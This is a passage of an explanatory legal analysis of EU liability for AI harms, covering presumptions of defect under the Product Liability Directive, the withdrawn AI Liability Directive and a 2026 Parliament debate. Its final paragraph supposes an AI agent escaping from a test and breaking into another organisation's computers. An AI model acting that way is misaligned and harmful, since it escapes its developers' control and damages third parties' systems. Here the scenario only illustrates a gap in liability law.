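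The court also presumes a defect if the app obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Failing to keep logs required by law can count as such a breach. If the app was defective and the injury is typical of the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.

Sometimes proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for instance because the woman would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. If she can show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, the court must then presume them. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions. The recitals expressly aim to avoid reversing the burden of proof, and a claimant who can't show that a defect is likely will still lose. Hacker and Holweg therefore overstate the change when they call it a "far-reaching reversal of the burden of proof".

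These rules help her less if D is bankrupt and she has to sue A or B, because she would then need to show that a particular company's component was defective. If the evidence points equally to A's weights and B's data, it isn't clear that a defect in either is "likely". The Directive leaves disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit to national law, so in some countries she may have to sue both companies to see both sets of records.

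The outcome may also depend on the country. Lanphear and colleagues, who advise companies on their defence, note that Finland and Sweden left the word "excessive" out of their proposals, which could make the presumptions easier to obtain. The Directive generally bars countries from setting stricter or looser rules than its own, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide whether this omission is allowed.

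Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary archive of unmodified models to make faults easier to trace. If a developer hadn't deposited its model, a court would presume the base model was defective, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. They accept that this presumption would require new legislation. The archive would be most useful for closed models, since anyone can already keep a copy of published weights.

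### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims under national law against someone at fault. It would have made these claims easier to prove and required providers of high-risk AI systems to disclose documentation and logs to claimants, according to *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024). That could have helped people whose losses the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover, such as the rejected job applicants.

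The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the Parliament and the member states, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). Claimants can still sue under national law. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to use the AI Act's requirements as a guide to how careful a company should have been. They also cite a 2013 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it learned that its search suggestions were defamatory. They think similar duties would apply to companies that modify AI models. But claimants usually have to prove fault. Hacker and Holweg, who want the proposal revived, consider that difficult and sometimes impossible when several companies contributed to a system.

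The European Parliament is divided over whether AI needs new liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for such rules in an October 2026 debate, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. Kokalari's answer doesn't deal with compensation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to an AI product.

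The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a new act to also cover the testing and development of AI. The Product Liability Directive would rarely help when an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into another organisation's computers. The developer could argue that it had not yet put the model on the market or into service, and the organisation couldn't claim in any case because only individuals can claim compensation under the directive.
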